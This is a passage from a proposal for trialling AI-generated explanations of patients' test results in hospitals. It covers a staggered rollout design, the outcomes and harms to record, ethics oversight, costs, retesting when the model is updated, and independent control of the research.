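Hospitals have run such trials before. *Prospective Audit and Feedback by Antibiotic Stewardship Teams to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* describes one in which 10 hospitals spent 24 weeks in the control condition and then adopted a new procedure one at a time, two weeks apart, in random order. According to *TREATment of Lower Respiratory Tract Infection in Selected Hospitals*, the design makes hospitals more willing to take part because all of them eventually get the intervention. But *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Self-Guided Intervention (MINDxYOU) for Reducing Stress* notes that the design is particularly suitable when there is strong evidence of benefit or little chance of harm. To meet that condition, explanations of test results would first have to do well in the earlier studies.

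The trial should record:

- decisions: how many patients who needed to call did so within a week, and how many called unnecessarily
- harm: delayed treatment, serious distress and clinically relevant errors
- appeals: requests for a doctor to review the advice, and how often the doctor changed it
- trust after an error: whether patients who received a correction followed the next piece of right advice

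Researchers should not plant errors in real patients' messages, so they would have to study trust after mistakes that occur naturally. They should also audit a random sample of messages, since appeals alone would miss many false reasons.

Serious harm may be too rare to be the main measure. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial that randomised 103 clinical officers in Kenya to work with or without a language model. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, which shows that large trials of models in everyday care are feasible. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, and the adjusted result was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. Measuring late calls to the clinic would give a clearer answer sooner, because they are more common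 than serious injuries.

A study at UW Health in Wisconsin already uses a similar rollout for AI summaries of cancer scans. Three randomised groups of doctors get the tool two months apart, according to TrialX's *Implementing AI-Assisted, Patient-Friendly Imaging Report Summaries to Enhance Oncology Care Delivery*. The study measures comprehension, anxiety and communication, mainly by survey, and does not list patients' decisions among its objectives. Its interviews exclude patients whose scans show that their disease has progressed, although a misunderstanding could matter most to them.

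*Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes two German trials with 300 patients each. The trials compare AI summaries with usual care but measure outcomes only once, straight after the consultation. They have a useful safety procedure, in which staff record distress, inaccuracies and formal complaints, and an independent overseer reviews the records every three months.

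The explanations would fail Study 4 if they led more patients with urgent results to wait too long, or if the trial ruled out any worthwhile improvement in patients' decisions. They would also fail if many patients ignored later correct advice after finding one error.

These results may not hold for the next version of the model. The hospital should repeat Study 1 before every update, using both the old records and a fresh sample, and run smaller versions of Studies 2 and 3 if the explanations have changed noticeably. Once every clinic has the tool, there is no comparison group, so the hospital should introduce a major update in stages and compare the clinics that have it with those still using the old version. A supplier may release several models during one trial, and a hospital that can't test each of them should stay on a tested version for longer.

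### Ethics, cost and control

In Study 3, participants should judge invented patients' results and learn the right answers afterwards. Study 4 carries more risk, so doctors should approve every message during the trial, and an independent board should be able to stop it. Ethics committees have waived individual consent for some staggered trials they considered low-risk. In one of these, *An Intervention to Increase Advance Care Planning Among Older Adults*, the researchers still told patients about the trial through flyers in clinics. A tool that might delay a patient's treatment is harder to call low-risk. Patients should at least know that a model wrote the explanation and be able to opt out.

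Even an accurate explanation can upset patients. Hasani and colleagues point out that plain language may make patients understand bad news that medical jargon would have hidden. They accept this so that patients can make informed decisions, and they make doctors available to discuss the news.

The early studies would be cheap. At CHIVE's cost of $1 to $2 per investigation, 300 records would take a few hundred dollars of computing, plus doctors' time. Baer and colleagues paid participants £3 each, and at that rate the 540 people in Study 2 would cost £1,620. Palod and colleagues paid up to $5 each, and at that maximum the 800 people in Study 3 would cost $4,000. Reaching people with low literacy would cost more, because many of them don't take part in online research. Study 4 would be by far the most expensive, but a hospital that already plans to introduce the tool could stagger the rollout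 and pay mainly for the extra measurement and auditing.

For Study 1, the researchers need to run the exact version of the model that patients will get, with the hospital's own instructions, thousands of times and without sending identifiable records outside the hospital. They also need the supplier to keep that version available until the study ends. They don't need access to the model's activations.

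University researchers should run the programme with the hospital, register the failure criteria in advance, and control the analysis and publication. The supplier should provide access and answer technical questions. In the German trials, one researcher is affiliated with the company that developed the tool, and the company contributes its own resources to the work. The team discloses this and has academic investigators oversee the analysis, but a public funder with no stake in the product would be better. Hospitals could also make access for testing a condition of buying the tool, since a supplier has little reason to volunteer for a study that its product might fail.
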